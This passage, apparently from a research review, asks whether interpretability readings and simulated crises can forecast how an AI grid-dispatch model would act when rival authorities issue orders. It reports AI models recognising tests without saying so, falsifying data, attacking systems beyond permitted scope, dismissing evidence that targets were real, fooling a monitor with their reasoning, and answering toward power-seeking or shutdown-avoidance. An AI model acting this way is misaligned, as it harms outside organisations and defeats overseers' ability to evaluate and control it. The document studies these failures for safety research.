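A real crisis resembles the conversations more than the stories. If the council's staff spend hours addressing the dispatch model as the province's faithful servant, a direction that at first separated lawful orders from unlawful ones may later separate the council's orders from everyone else's.

These results don't show that the model's values changed. Lampinen and colleagues measured how the model represented answers that were already in front of it, and they say that this cannot easily establish how those representations contribute to producing an answer. The ethics direction reversed only in the warm-up, where nobody had tried to separate ethics from the answer the game required. The factuality direction followed each side of the argument, which also suggests that the model was playing a role. In the terms of the values view, the conversation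 may have changed the model's description of the situation, D, but not its standard, V.

This is only partly reassuring for the operator, because the capital still loses power if the dispatch model cuts it off while playing the province's servant. A stable standard helps the operator predict the model's behavior only if the operator can also predict which role the model will play.

Correcting the model by intervening on its internal state could fail for the same reason. In a separate experiment, researchers found a direction that pushed the model toward answering "Yes" when there was no earlier conversation in its context. The same push moved the model toward "No" on questions about chakras after the chakra conversation, but still moved it toward "Yes" on questions about consciousness after the consciousness conversation. An intervention that works in one long conversation may therefore fail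 in another.

### Structure that a model builds from its context

The conversations changed how Gemma represented subjects it had already learned about. A crisis may also contain a pattern that is absent from the training data. If a model based its response on that pattern, it would be responding to something nobody could have read in advance. Researchers have found that models form representations of new patterns, but it is less clear that they can use them.

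In *Language Models Struggle to Use Representations Learned In-Context*, Lepori, Linzen and colleagues (2026) studied this by assigning unrelated words to the squares of a grid and giving a model a long list of the words visited on a random walk. After enough of the walk, the model's activations for words on neighbouring squares become similar, and the layout of the grid appears in them. Lepori and colleagues call such a representation *inert* in a given context if a researcher can decode it but it doesn't affect the model's response, and *deployable* if it does.

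Four open-weight models made little use of these representations. They could usually name a valid next word when they continued the walk directly, but they struggled when the walk was in the user's message and they had to continue it at the start of their reply, only a few tokens later. The map was at least as clear in their activations in the second case. In a harder task, the models saw examples of a rule, such as moving two squares down, and had to apply it to a new word. One of the better results was about 40 per cent accuracy on a four-by-four grid. Some models exceeded 75 per cent when the prompt stated every word's coordinates, so the rule itself was not the main difficulty.

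Written reasoning helped somewhat. Gemini 2.5 and GPT-5 models did better than the open-weight ones when the words lay along a line, but their accuracy collapsed on grids. The two Gemini models made almost no mistakes once they had the coordinates. All of these models date from 2025, and newer ones may do better.

If the result carries over to less artificial patterns, it limits how much of a response a model can newly build on encounter. The dispatch model might register in its activations that the council's orders always follow messages from one particular general, yet not act on that pattern. Its response would then have to come mainly from concepts it already had, or from patterns that somebody had put into words. That would make early readings more useful. But the model could put the pattern into words itself, in its chain of thought, and a reading taken in the spring would miss that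 sentence because it had not yet been written.

A model's activations also change with context in more than one way. Hosseini, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Context Structure Reshapes the Representational Geometry of Language Models*, treated the activations for successive tokens as points on a path through Gemma 2 27B. If v₁ and v₂ are two successive steps along the path, the angle between them,

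arccos(v₁ · v₂ / (|v₁| |v₂|)),

measures how sharply the path turns. A straighter path is easier to extend, which may help the model predict the next token. On random walks over a grid of 36 words, the path became straighter as the context grew from 64 to 1,024 tokens. Average straightness had a correlation of 0.99 with the scores the model gave to valid next words, though this figure rests on only five context lengths.

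The link disappeared when the context consisted of questions with sample answers. The path straightened only over the repeated template, and its straightness was unrelated to whether the model solved the task. Hosseini and colleagues suggest that the model uses different methods in different contexts. An investigator who had validated straightness as a sign that the model grasped a situation in running text could not rely on that sign when the model answered questions about the same situation.

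### A change that reasoning kept out of the answers

A reading can also be accurate about the model but misleading about its behaviour. In *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models*, Kaplan (2026) trained copies of Qwen3.5-9B, a small model that can reason before it answers, on 6,000 medical questions. The share of subtly harmful answers in the training data ranged from none to all. Kaplan then tested whether each copy would decline resources, access or influence that a task did not require, using 30 questions, each worded six ways. Kaplan also used published monitoring code to measure how far the activations had moved along directions for traits such as power-seeking. These directions resemble persona vectors.

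All figures in the table are relative to a copy trained only on correct advice. The internal reading is a percentage of the shift in the copy trained only on harmful answers. The other columns give the change in the share of acceptable answers, in percentage points.

| Harmful share of training data | Internal power-seeking reading | Answers without reasoning | Answers with reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
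| 25% | 20% | −4.7 | 0.0 |
| 50% | 49% | −15.0 | −0.9 |
| 75% | 71% | −30.4 | −1.2 |
| 90% | 94% | −36.1 | −8.7 |
| 100% | 100% | −42.9 | −12.1 |

When the model answered without reasoning, the reading closely tracked its answers. In the copy trained on 75 per cent harmful data, both had moved 71 per cent of the way to their final values. With reasoning switched on, Kaplan could not distinguish the same copy's answers from those of the copy trained on correct advice, and the answers changed clearly only at 90 per cent harmful data. Kaplan therefore treats the reading as a measure of what the model learned, "not as a prediction of what a reasoning model will say".

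The figures at 25 per cent are uncertain. Two training runs that differed only in their random seed gave power-seeking readings 16 percentage points apart, so a reading of 20 per cent is barely above the noise. The test also could not distinguish a drop of 4.7 points in the answers from no change. By 50 per cent, the reading and the answers without reasoning had both clearly changed.

More seriously, harmless training also shifted the power-seeking reading. The shift from correct medical advice alone was roughly double the additional shift from harmful answers. Yet the copy trained only on correct advice gave answers that were no more self-interested than before. If the dispatch model's developers updated it with a new engineering manual, its power-seeking reading might jump for reasons unrelated to power. They could interpret the jump only by comparing it with the jump from a similar update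 known to be harmless.

Even a little reasoning hid most of the change. In the copy with 75 per cent harmful data, allowing 256 tokens of reasoning reduced the drop from 20.9 points to 4.7, even though that limit cut off 87 per cent of the runs before the model had finished. Replacing the reasoning with meaningless filler, such as repeated dots, also seemed to reduce the drop somewhat, though this result is less certain. Fewer than 2 per cent of replies combined plotting in the reasoning with an innocent answer.

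Kaplan offers three explanations, which could all be partly right. The medical examples contained no reasoning, so training on them may have mainly changed how the model answers when it doesn't reason first. Reasoning may also let the original safety training regain influence. Finally, reasoning pushes every copy toward the top of the scale, which leaves less room for differences between them, though this can't account for most of a 30-point gap.

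The early reading would therefore predict the dispatch model's hurried responses better than its considered ones. The operator would need to know how long the model will have to think, and a ten-minute deadline in an emergency might cut its reasoning short. More reasoning also does not necessarily make a model safer. Kaplan chose questions whose right answer no reasonable reviewer would dispute, so the reasoning could return to good behaviour. The rival orders have no such answer, and on the night of the forty pages the model's reasoning made the outcome depend on a statute number.

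In Kaplan's study, the unmodified Qwen also received 100 harmful medical exchanges before each test question, written as though it had given the answers itself. Even this long context hardly changed its answers about self-interest, and it gave no harmful answer to any medical question it answered. But it left 55 of 790 test questions unanswered because it reasoned until it ran out of tokens. This never happened after 100 correct exchanges, and few people measuring a model's values would think to test for it. A dispatch model in that state would neither obey nor defect from either authority, and the grid would stay on whatever schedule was already running.

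### Why a decoded option need not be a considered one

Suppose a probe did find the lockout in the dispatch model's activations shortly before the model acted. Concluding that the model was considering a lockout would combine three claims that Sion separates: that the activations contain information about a possible future, that the model produced this information by working through that future, and that the information influenced its choice. Evidence for one of these claims does not establish the others.

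The idea of looking for unchosen futures comes partly from neuroscience. In 2007 Johnson and Redish recorded cells in the hippocampus of rats that had paused at a junction in a maze. The position they decoded from the cells moved ahead of the animal, sometimes down one path and then down the other. Sion's experiments show how easily a probe can seem to find the same thing in a language model.

Sion gave Gemma 4 31B written descriptions of branching paths and asked it to choose one of two first moves. A probe then had to identify a state on the path the model had rejected. In the first design, this was the final state, which had the lowest reward in the prompt in all 300 trial cases, so a program that could only compare numbers would have found it. A later analysis showed that a probe could also find the rejected path's state by elimination if it recognised the corresponding state on the chosen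 path.

To block this shortcut, Sion built pairs of cases in which the model's choice and the representations of the candidate states were identical, but the correct answer differed. A decoder using only the choice and the candidates would give the same answer in both cases, so it could be right in at most one. On these pairs, the probe's accuracy was close to chance.

A probe that decoded "lock out both authorities" from the dispatch model might be exploiting similar clues. The standing instructions might mention a lockout procedure, or the probe might predict the lockout from signs that the model is about to do something else. To show that the model was using the representation, an investigator would have to change it and see whether the model's choice changed too.

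### Turning activations into sentences

The natural language autoencoders that Fraser-Taliente and colleagues developed, which put an activation into words and rebuild it from them, allow this kind of test. They also don't require the investigator to guess beforehand what to look for. The researchers score the result by the fraction of variance explained,

FVE = 1 − (average squared error of the rebuilt activation) / (variance of the original activations).

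A score of 0 means the autoencoder does no better than always guessing the average activation, and 1 means it reconstructs activations perfectly. The autoencoders for three Claude models reached between 0.6 and 0.8.

One test gave Claude Opus 4.6 the first line of a rhyming couplet, "He saw a carrot and had to grab it". Before the model wrote the second line, the description of its activations already mentioned a rabbit, and the model ended the couplet with that word. The researchers then edited the description, replacing the rabbit with a mouse and the carrots with cheese. They converted both versions back into activations and added the difference to the model's activations at the end of the first line. About half the time, the model changed its rhyme as intended, usually to "mouse" or "house". So the description had identified a plan that influenced the choice of rhyme, although the model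 had formed that plan only one line earlier.

In another case, an early version of Opus 4.6 sometimes replied in Russian or another foreign language to messages written in English. The descriptions mentioned the language well before the first foreign word appeared, and sometimes before the message contained any plausible cue. This led the researchers to training examples with prompts translated into English and answers left in the original language. A reading during one response helped explain a general habit, which is closer to what the operator of the dispatch model needs, although the researchers had already seen the habit before they took the reading.

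The method also gives some idea of when a response takes shape. In one test, a calculating tool returned 492 for a sum whose answer was 491. Opus 4.6 reported 491 and did not mention the discrepancy, despite instructions to report results accurately. The descriptions suggested that the model had worked out 491 before it called the tool. References to deception did not appear until the token where it gave its answer, and the researchers concluded that it had noticed the discrepancy at that point rather than planned to mislead anyone.

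The most consistent finding is that models sometimes recognise a test without mentioning it. According to Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), the descriptions showed signs of this in 16 per cent of tests for destructive actions while coding and on 26 per cent of problems in a popular coding benchmark, but in less than 1 per cent of real conversations. In a separate exercise, an automated investigator without access to a deliberately misaligned model's training data found the model's hidden motive in 12 to 15 per cent of attempts with the descriptions and in under 3 per cent without them.

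### How far to trust the descriptions

The descriptions often contain false details. In the couplet test, they referred to lines that were not in the prompt. Readers can catch such errors by checking the prompt, but they cannot check claims about the model's reasoning this way. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) points out that the reconstruction score compares activations, not claims, so a high score does not mean that the description is true. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that claims were more reliable when they concerned general themes rather than specifics, and when they recurred at several neighbouring tokens.

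Further training does not clearly solve this. The rate of false claims stayed roughly flat for the Claude models. In *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations*, Chen (2026) found that standard training in three other model families made the descriptions more useful for predicting behaviour but also added more unsupported details. In *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, Bazzani and Mossing (2026) had more success by rewarding true claims and penalising false ones during a short final stage of training. Doing this throughout training made the descriptions vague.

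The method is also limited by how much compute it needs. It generates about 500 tokens for each activation, so describing all of the roughly 25,000 tokens in the dispatch model's forty pages would take about 12.5 million tokens. An operator would have to sample, and sampling can miss the important moment. In a blackmail test, descriptions of 50 randomly chosen tokens showed less awareness of being tested than the model's own written text did.

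Bazzani and Mossing tried describing the average of many neighbouring activations instead. This worked well when the model had invented a record and the invention ran through a whole passage, but badly for a secret word that appeared in the descriptions mainly at the start of a reply. On the night of the forty pages, the outcome depended on one outdated citation, the sort of detail that averaging would obscure.

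The descriptions might still serve as an alarm if used selectively. If the dispatch model began to represent both authorities as noise on a faulty channel, an operator who was watching might see this in time to intervene, provided the model did not yet control the means of doing so. The alarm would go off while the response was forming, perhaps minutes before the lockout.

### Reading one response does not forecast another

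A year before a situation arises, the operator has only the model's activations on other situations and must infer from them what it would do with a different input. Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) tested this kind of inference in *Would this change your answer?*. They collected odd behaviours from ordinary use and edited the prompts to find out what caused them. For example, Gemma 3 27B misdescribed the range of a short piece of code in 26 of 30 attempts. When they renamed two parameters from "max" and "min" to "a" and "b", it made the error only once in 30.

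They then asked Claude Opus 4.8 to predict whether a given edit would change a behaviour. In some trials it had only the transcript, and in others it could also use one of three tools for reading activations, including natural language autoencoders and sparse autoencoders. None of the tools improved its predictions for Gemma or for a smaller Qwen model. The tools also didn't improve the predictions of models from OpenAI and Google.

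The tools usually revealed both the detail that the edit changed and the behaviour in question, but almost never the connection between them. The autoencoder's descriptions explicitly stated that the detail caused the behaviour in only 0.6 per cent of the cases where the edit really changed a behaviour.

Bazzani and Mossing got a similar result when they tested whether descriptions could show that a misleading hint had caused a wrong answer. Several changes to the method improved other scores but not this one. They suggest that activations may carry little information about what the model would have done with a different input. This would make sense, because activations come from running the model on one input, and the weights determine how it would respond to all the others.

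The result doesn't rule out every kind of forecast from activations. In the bracket experiment, attention heads helped predict how small models would treat new strings, but those researchers had many similar models to learn from and knew which two rules to look for. The tools that Karvonen and colleagues tested had neither advantage.

Training a model on the results of such experiments worked better. Karvonen and colleagues showed models their own transcripts with proposed edits and trained them to predict whether the edits would change their behaviour. The models' predictions improved for behaviours they had not trained on, for prompts from a different source, and for questions about whether removing a planted hint would change their answer. A dispatch model trained this way might forecast some of its own responses better than an outside investigator could. However, every forecast in these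 tests was about a specific edit to a prompt the researchers already had.

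## Whether simulated crises can stand in for the real one

Karvonen and colleagues always started from an existing prompt. The operator of the dispatch model has no prompt from the night of the rival orders, but investigators could invent two sets of signed orders a year beforehand and see which one a copy of the model obeys. Park preferred roughly this method to inspecting a network's internals.

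### What a run can show

Each simulation shows directly what the model does in the context tried, and investigators need no theory of how the weights produce that response. They can also change one detail at a time. If they ran a thousand versions of the night of the forty pages that differed only in names, dates and citations, the model might give the power to the council in about half of them. The operator would then know that no firm forecast is possible and could have people ready to step in.

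*Unpredictability of AI Alignment Is Not Always Bad for AI Safety* (Spelda and Stritecky, 2025) argues that nobody can predict that a model will respond safely to a forbidden request, so someone has to run the model and inspect the response. The paper treats a response as a series of steps, and the model may depart from the safe answer at any of them. It then looks for the smallest limit on mistakes that the best possible learner could guarantee. Under a standard assumption in complexity theory, no fast algorithm can even approximate this limit. The paper's conclusion is too strong, because a particular response can be easy to guess even when the worst-case limit is impossible to compute quickly. But inspecting an actual response does avoid the need to predict it.

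### From a thousand crises to a million

Developers usually test a model on hundreds or thousands of prompts, and people may then send it billions. A behaviour that never appeared in testing can therefore appear in use, even if the two sets of prompts are of the same kind. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, developed a way to extrapolate from the small set to the large one. They measure the chance that each test prompt produces the behaviour, however small, and study how the largest of these chances grows with the number of prompts. They convert each chance p into a score,

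score = −ln(−ln p),

and assume that the score reached by about one prompt in n follows a straight line:

score ≈ c + d × ln n.

The assumption comes from extreme value theory, a branch of statistics about the largest values in big samples. The researchers estimate c and d from the ten highest scores in the test, then extend the line.

Suppose investigators try 1,000 invented crises. In ten of them the dispatch model has at least a 1 in 10,000 chance of locking out both authorities, and in one of those ten the chance is at least 1 in 1,000. If the investigators had run each crisis once, they would probably have seen no lockouts. But they can plot how many crises reach each of these two probabilities and extend a line through the points to forecast the risk across many more crises.

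| Number of crises | Chance of a lockout in about the worst of them | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.01% | Measured |
| 1,000 | 0.1% | Measured |
| 10,000 | 0.6% | Forecast |
| 100,000 | 2% | Forecast |
| 1,000,000 | 5% | Forecast |

Jones and colleagues tested the method on requests for instructions on making dangerous substances. When they used 900 requests to forecast the worst of 90,000, 86 per cent of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the truth. They also gave a Claude model up to 100,000 different system prompts, each assigning it a job and a personality, and asked two-option questions about gaining power, avoiding shutdown or copying itself elsewhere. Their forecasts of the highest chance of a misaligned answer were off by an average of 5 percentage points. The error rose to 14 points in the cases that matter most, where no prompt in the small sample had made the misaligned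 answer more likely than the other. A model that acts through tools may behave differently from one answering multiple-choice questions.

Measuring such small chances can take a lot of computing. Jones and colleagues mostly measured the probability of one specific output, which takes only one pass through the model. The dispatch model may write forty pages before it acts, so investigators would have to sample its responses. Running 1,000 crises 10,000 times each would take at least 16 years on one chip that performs 10^15 operations a second, or about six days on 1,000 such chips. Investigators could avoid much of this computing by dropping crises that look harmless after a few hundred runs.

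Sampling fails altogether for much rarer behaviours. If nobody sees the behaviour in a million runs, its probability could be 10^−10 or 10^−20. Wu and Hilton (2024), in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, set out the problem of estimating

Pr[C(M(x)) = 1], with x drawn from D,

where D is a distribution of inputs, M is the model, and C equals 1 when the output has the property of interest. They studied the simplest case, in which the property is that the model's most probable next token is a particular one. One of their methods extrapolates from the scores the model gives to possible tokens. The other, importance sampling, worked better. It searches for inputs that produce the rare output and then corrects for having looked in unusual places. For example, suppose that one message in a million mentions an emergency decree, but the search makes half of them do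 so. Each such message then counts for only two millionths of an ordinary one. If a tenth of the messages in the search mention a decree and produce the behaviour, its estimated probability is 0.1 × 0.000002, or 1 in 5 million.

*Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) divides the search into stages. It scores each input by how close it comes to producing the behaviour, then multiplies the chance of reaching the first score level by the chance of reaching the second from there, and so on. If a tenth of inputs pass each of nine levels in turn, the overall probability is 10^−9, although no single stage involves anything rarer than one in ten. However, the method still estimates the probability of a single token, which is very different from a lockout after hours of messages.

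### The crises that nobody writes

All these methods need test inputs that resemble those the model will face. Jones and colleagues assume that test prompts and later prompts come from the same distribution, and they did not study what happens when the distributions differ. Wu and Hilton define their problem only relative to a given input distribution, D. For an unprecedented crisis, D is the distribution of crises that the investigators' program generates. If that program always includes one ministry and one council, it may produce an extreme quarrel between them after a million attempts, but it will never produce a quarrel among three armies.

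A simple bound shows how much this matters. Suppose the program covers a share s of the crises that could occur, weighted by how likely they are, and the model defects in a share r of the crises covered. Its overall rate of defection then lies between

s × r and s × r + (1 − s).

If r is one in a million and s is 95 per cent, the overall rate could be anything from about one in a million to 5 per cent. Measuring r more precisely would not narrow that range, and nobody knows s.

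For ordinary use, developers can avoid the problem by reusing real conversations. The method in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (2026) keeps the beginning of a past conversation and has a new model write the next reply. Developers can check the resulting estimates against what the model does after release. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes a similar exercise with 54,218 coding tasks from the company's staff. Monitors flagged serious misbehaviour, such as getting around access controls without permission, in 34 runs by GPT-6 Astra and 73 by its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. These results are good evidence about the kinds of coding tasks OpenAI's staff had already set, but not about unprecedented crises, since a record of past work contains none.

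*An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (Anthropic, 2026) covers four incidents in which Claude models gained access to outside organisations' real systems during security exercises. Anthropic had tested the models in many exercises before, but never in one that mixed signs of simulation with signs of reality and had no intended solution within the permitted scope. It has since added such exercises to its tests, and expects that the tests still have other gaps.

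### When the model suspects a test

Even a well-chosen crisis may mislead if the model detects that it is simulated. Apollo Research tested GPT-6 Astra for deception and sabotage before its release, and OpenAI reports that the model's reasoning showed awareness of being evaluated in 41.1 per cent of samples, and in 50.6 per cent at the highest reasoning setting. In one task, Astra falsified data in 17 of 10,000 runs, whereas GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 36 of 100. Apollo nevertheless concluded that low rates of misbehaviour were not substantial evidence about Astra's alignment either way, because Astra showed this awareness and Apollo had only three days to test it.

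OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra shows more signs of evaluation awareness than GPT-6 Astra. Mowshowitz (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, suggests assuming that future Astra models will always be aware of evaluations unless OpenAI changes its approach. A comparison of two models is weak evidence for "always", but developers can't count on the problem disappearing as models improve.

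If suspicion were spread evenly over the runs, investigators could correct for it. Let t be the share of runs in which the model suspects a test, a its rate of defection in those runs, and b its rate in the others. Then

observed rate = t × a + (1 − t) × b.

If the model suspects a test half the time and never defects when it does, an observed defection rate of 1 per cent means that b is 2 per cent. But suspicion is probably strongest in the most dramatic crises, which are the ones the operator wants to know about. A model can also suspect a test without saying so, as the descriptions of Claude's activations showed. When OpenAI left out the coding tasks in which either model's reasoning mentioned a test, Astra still had about 57 per cent fewer serious flags than Sol. This suggests that stated suspicion does not fully explain Astra's improvement, but it does not rule out an effect of unstated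 suspicion.

Suspecting a simulation can also make a model behave worse. UK AISI put Astra in simulated security exercises and found that it attacked targets outside the exercise in 60 of 499 runs. When the instructions more explicitly ruled out internet access, it did so in 2 of 500. Astra often considered, correctly, that its surroundings might be simulated. UK AISI could not tell whether Astra would have attacked targets it believed were real.

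### When the model takes reality for a test

In the incidents at Anthropic, the models made the opposite mistake. Their instructions described a simulation without internet access, but a misconfiguration had left them connected. Anthropic found that Claude Mythos 5 kept calling its surroundings simulated and explained away evidence that they were real. Investigators later showed the same evidence, one piece at a time, to other copies of the model, which judged 79 per cent of it to come from real systems. During the incident, the model had clearly recognised such evidence in about 1 per cent of its steps. The model could evidently interpret the evidence correctly, but something in the context prevented it from doing so.

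The investigators also reran the model from the point where it was about to commit to its most harmful plan. When they added signs that the systems were real, the model said the systems might be real in about 88 per cent of runs, up from about 11 per cent. But it took actions outside the exercise about 45 per cent of the time with or without those signs. Only an unambiguous statement that the system was real reliably stopped it from carrying out the plan by the original route.

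If hints that a crisis is real change what a model says but not what it does, that reflects badly on the model. But it also means that the model's behaviour in a simulation may be a fair guide to its behaviour in a real situation that is equally ambiguous. Investigators can test for this by running each crisis twice, once with signs that it is real and once with signs that it is invented. If the model acts the same way both times, they have some reason to trust the simulations, though the evidence is limited because both versions are invented.

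A rerun can also show that a real event gave much too favourable an impression of a model. In another incident, an internal research model identified its target as real and stopped at once. When the investigators reran it from the same point, it backed away only about 5 per cent of the time.

Anthropic then built simulated versions of the incidents. Claude Mythos 5 took at least one severely harmful action in 82 per cent of runs of the main scenario, compared with 31 per cent for Claude Opus 5 and 33 per cent for Claude Mythos 5.1, both newer models. The newer models did so only after stating, correctly this time, that the environment was simulated. Anthropic is therefore cautious about applying the results to the real world. It also warns that the rates are probably too high, since the automated tester was trying to provoke harmful behaviour.

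An operator should still take such results seriously. Suppose the dispatch model locks out both authorities in a simulation because it believes that no real grid is involved. Its behaviour on the real night depends on whether it recognises that night as real, and a night when two authorities both have lawful control looks very much like an exercise. If the model's training included thousands of invented constitutional crises and no real ones, it might even be reasonable for the model to assume that the next one was invented too. Anthropic suspects that training in simulated environments biases its models towards this assumption. Training on invented crises, unlike testing a copy, changes the model's weights, so developers who train on them would also need to teach the model to act as though each one might be real.

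Someone also has to judge what happened in each run, and nobody can read ten million of them. One of Anthropic's automated monitors flagged only about 1 per cent of Mythos 5's actions during the incident, because it accepted the model's reasoning that nothing real was at stake. When investigators hid that reasoning, the monitor flagged about half.

### The hours before the decision

The runs in these incidents lasted about 10 to 34 hours, and some included around 2,000 actions. A test that presents two orders and asks for a decision omits this long stretch of prior activity. To see whether a model's own activity affects how it follows instructions, Anthropic inserted a reminder that only systems named in the task were in scope. Claude Mythos 5 stopped in 90 per cent of reruns when the reminder was the last thing in its context, 55 per cent when one turn of its own activity followed the reminder,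 and 40 per cent when three turns did. It never stopped without a reminder. Two other models showed the same pattern.

Suppose the dispatch model has a standing instruction never to take sole control of the grid. In a short test, the instruction appears just above the rival orders, but in a real crisis, hours of the model's own switching decisions may separate them. Nobody has shown that an instruction keeps losing influence over hours, but a short test would give this one its best chance of working.

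Mythos 5's account of its situation also changed over time. Soon after it committed to its plan, it acknowledged possible effects on real systems in up to 88 per cent of its answers to investigators' questions. The figure later fell almost to zero, then rose again to about 40 per cent when software replaced the model's long context with a summary for the second time. A faithful simulation of the dispatch model would therefore have to reproduce even when its context is summarised.

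Investigators can recover some of this history by replaying a real record up to a chosen point. But if the record comes from another model, the new model inherits decisions it might never have made. Anthropic doesn't consider such replays a reliable measure of how newer models would behave. Starting from the beginning avoids this problem, but then someone has to simulate everything the model interacts with.

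A simulation of the night of the rival orders has to include the ministry, the council and the courts. Another language model could write their messages, but the messages may sound like a language model's, which Anthropic mentions as one sign that a situation is simulated. People could play the officials more convincingly, but only in a few dozen runs. Small failures also matter. In the fourth incident, an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 had made its task impossible and tried to stop, but the command for stopping didn't work. It tried to give up seven more times during the run, which ended with it breaking into someone else's system. A tidy simulation in which the dispatch model's call for help always goes through would miss this kind of outcome. It would also miss the effect of having to search for the relevant facts, which greatly changed the rate of harm in Jaipersaud and Creager's mailbox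 experiments.

Anthropic is now extending its tests to impossible tasks, settings with several agents and runs of thousands of turns. These long runs cost far more than short ones, so investigators can test far fewer crises and must choose between covering many kinds briefly and a few in depth.

### Letting each method direct the other

Simulation is the better method when the response depends on a long chain of reasoning, as on the night of the forty pages, or when nobody knows which rule to look for, as with the bracket models' first-symbol rule. An early reading of the model's activations is better when the model behaves well in every simulation because it recognises them all as simulations. Its behaviour then reveals little, but the reading might show that it represents each crisis as an exercise. Readings are also quick enough to repeat during the real crisis, when there is no time to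 simulate the next ten hours.

An operator could use values measured from a model's activations to rank possible crises by danger, then reserve long, expensive simulations for those ranked highest. If descriptions of the activations showed that the model had identified a crisis as a test, investigators could look for the detail that revealed this, change it and run the simulation again.

Simulations could also show which readings are worth taking. Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company whose name closely resembled that of its fictional target. When Anthropic reran the incident with stronger evidence that the company was real, the model still acted against it about two-thirds of the time, roughly as often as before. A notice on the company's system that access was not permitted reduced the rate to 23 per cent, and most of those cases were harmless reading of pages. A firmer note from the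 user reduced it to zero. The model's behaviour depended on whether it thought it had permission. This resembles the kind of coarse rule that could make up for the missing input, although the evidence comes from variations on a single incident.

If similar experiments showed that the dispatch model locks out the authorities only when it classifies their orders as a technical fault, investigators would know what to look for in its activations and could train a probe on hundreds of simulated lockouts. They could then check the probe on small real events that the model has no reason to treat as tests, such as a faulty command link or conflicting instructions from two managers.

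## What the answer changes when many AI systems face the same crisis

A constitutional crisis would probably affect many AI systems at once. If neighbouring regions also ran their grids with language models, each model might see another lock out its own authorities before it had to decide. Forecasters would then need to predict how many systems will defect, which is a different problem from predicting whether one will. Sociologists have studied the human version since the 1970s, and their best-known theory assumes that each person's response exists before the event.

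### Riots that depend on one person

Granovetter (1978), in *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior*, imagines 100 people in a square who might riot. Each has a threshold, the number of others who must join before that person does. One person has a threshold of 0, another of 1, and so on up to 99. The first breaks a window, which brings in the second, and those two bring in the third, until all 100 are rioting. If someone with a threshold of 2 replaces the person with a threshold of 1, the first person still breaks a window but nobody else joins, even though the two crowds are almost identical.

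In general, let r(t) be the share of people rioting at step t, and F(r) the share whose threshold is r or less. Then

r(t + 1) = F(r(t)),

and the riot stops growing when r = F(r). The result can be extremely sensitive to F. If thresholds follow a bell curve with an average of 25, about six people riot when the standard deviation is just below 12.2, and nearly all 100 do when it is just above. Someone who had measured every threshold with a small error could still predict the wrong outcome.

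The economist Timur Kuran used a similar model to explain why revolutions surprise people. In his model (*Sparks and prairie fires*, 1989), people who dislike their government hide their views while the opposition seems weak, and openly support it once it looks strong enough. Those who dislike the government most switch first. Because nobody can see these private preferences, a government may look secure shortly before it collapses. In September 1977, 16 months before the shah of Iran fled, the CIA judged his position very secure. Even Ayatollah Khomeini, who led the revolution, told close associates in the spring of 1978 that the shah would survive the unrest.

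In both models, the thresholds or preferences exist before the event, so anyone who knew them all would be much less surprised by it. Kuran takes private preferences as given. Granovetter argues that even members of a lynch mob bring their "contingent dispositions to act" with them, and that these mostly stay the same while their behaviour changes. But he also says that a threshold is specific to one situation and hard to measure before the behaviour occurs. He describes how David Dozier tried to predict when women in five Korean villages would adopt family planning, using adoption records from 18 others. The predictions were very good when the women's characteristics explained more than half of the variation in thresholds, but Dozier could not have measured some of those characteristics before the adoptions began.

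### Iranians who could not have said what they would do

The sociologist Charles Kurzman interviewed people who had lived through the Iranian revolution and concluded that many of them had no settled threshold for joining the protests. In *Can Understanding Undermine Explanation?* (2004), he considers a survey that asks people whether they support a protest, how large it would have to be before they joined, and whether they expect it to grow that large. In 1977 most Iranians would have been too afraid to answer, which fits Kuran's account. But Kurzman argues that their preferences also changed. In September 1978 Mehdi Bazargan, a liberal opponent of the shah, still favoured a constitutional monarchy and said he did not believe religious scholars could run a government, but he joined Khomeini the next month.

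Kurzman accepts that people are more likely to join a protest when they expect a larger turnout, as surveys of protest movements in the Netherlands, West Germany and East Germany found. But he objects to treating a person's response to expected turnout as constant. He argues that it would have been meaningless to ask Iranians what they would do if the whole country seemed to be rising up before that happened. They could not have imagined everything that would matter to them, such as which side each relative would take, or how far to trust a friend who whispered that everybody was going to be there.

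Kurzman also claims that such confusion may make causal explanation impossible, which is harder to accept. The historian Nikki Keddie compares revolutions to hurricanes, which scientists cannot forecast far ahead but could, with enough information, trace back to their calmer beginnings. In *Against anti-explanation*, Ramírez (2021) replies directly to Kurzman and argues that causal explanations can include chance and disruption, for example through catalysts and feedback loops.

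Francesca Polletta studied the American civil rights sit-ins of the early 1960s. Participants described the protests as sudden and unpredictable ("It was like a fever"), although activists had been organising for a long time. People can therefore experience a response as spontaneous when its causes were already in place. Kurzman answers that this explanation becomes less plausible the further events depart from routine, because people then make more conscious decisions.

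The Iranian evidence shows that asking people is a poor way to forecast a revolution, but it is weaker evidence that no thresholds existed. In Audi's terms, an Iranian in 1977 might already have been disposed to join without having any belief about it, or might merely have been capable of joining. To find out which, someone would have had to put the same person into the crowds of 1978 several times, with different friends and different rumours.

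### Measuring a number or a function

Researchers can give copies of an AI model a context in which ten, a hundred or five hundred other systems have already defected, and see what each copy does. If the model stores a threshold, better inspection could in principle find it. For example, a feature might track how many other systems have defected, and the model might change its behavior whenever that feature passed a certain level. An investigator who knew this level for every model could calculate F and work out how far a defection would spread.

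If the model computes its response on encounter, there may be no single number to find. What investigators can learn is a function,

P(defect | x, r),

where r is the share of other systems that have defected and x is the rest of the context, including what those systems did and how they justified it. A threshold is the special case in which x makes no difference and the probability jumps from 0 to 1 at one value of r. Since other systems help to produce both x and r, investigators can't forecast each system separately and add up the results. They have to follow the whole exchange forward, and simulations of it have the same limits as simulations of one system.

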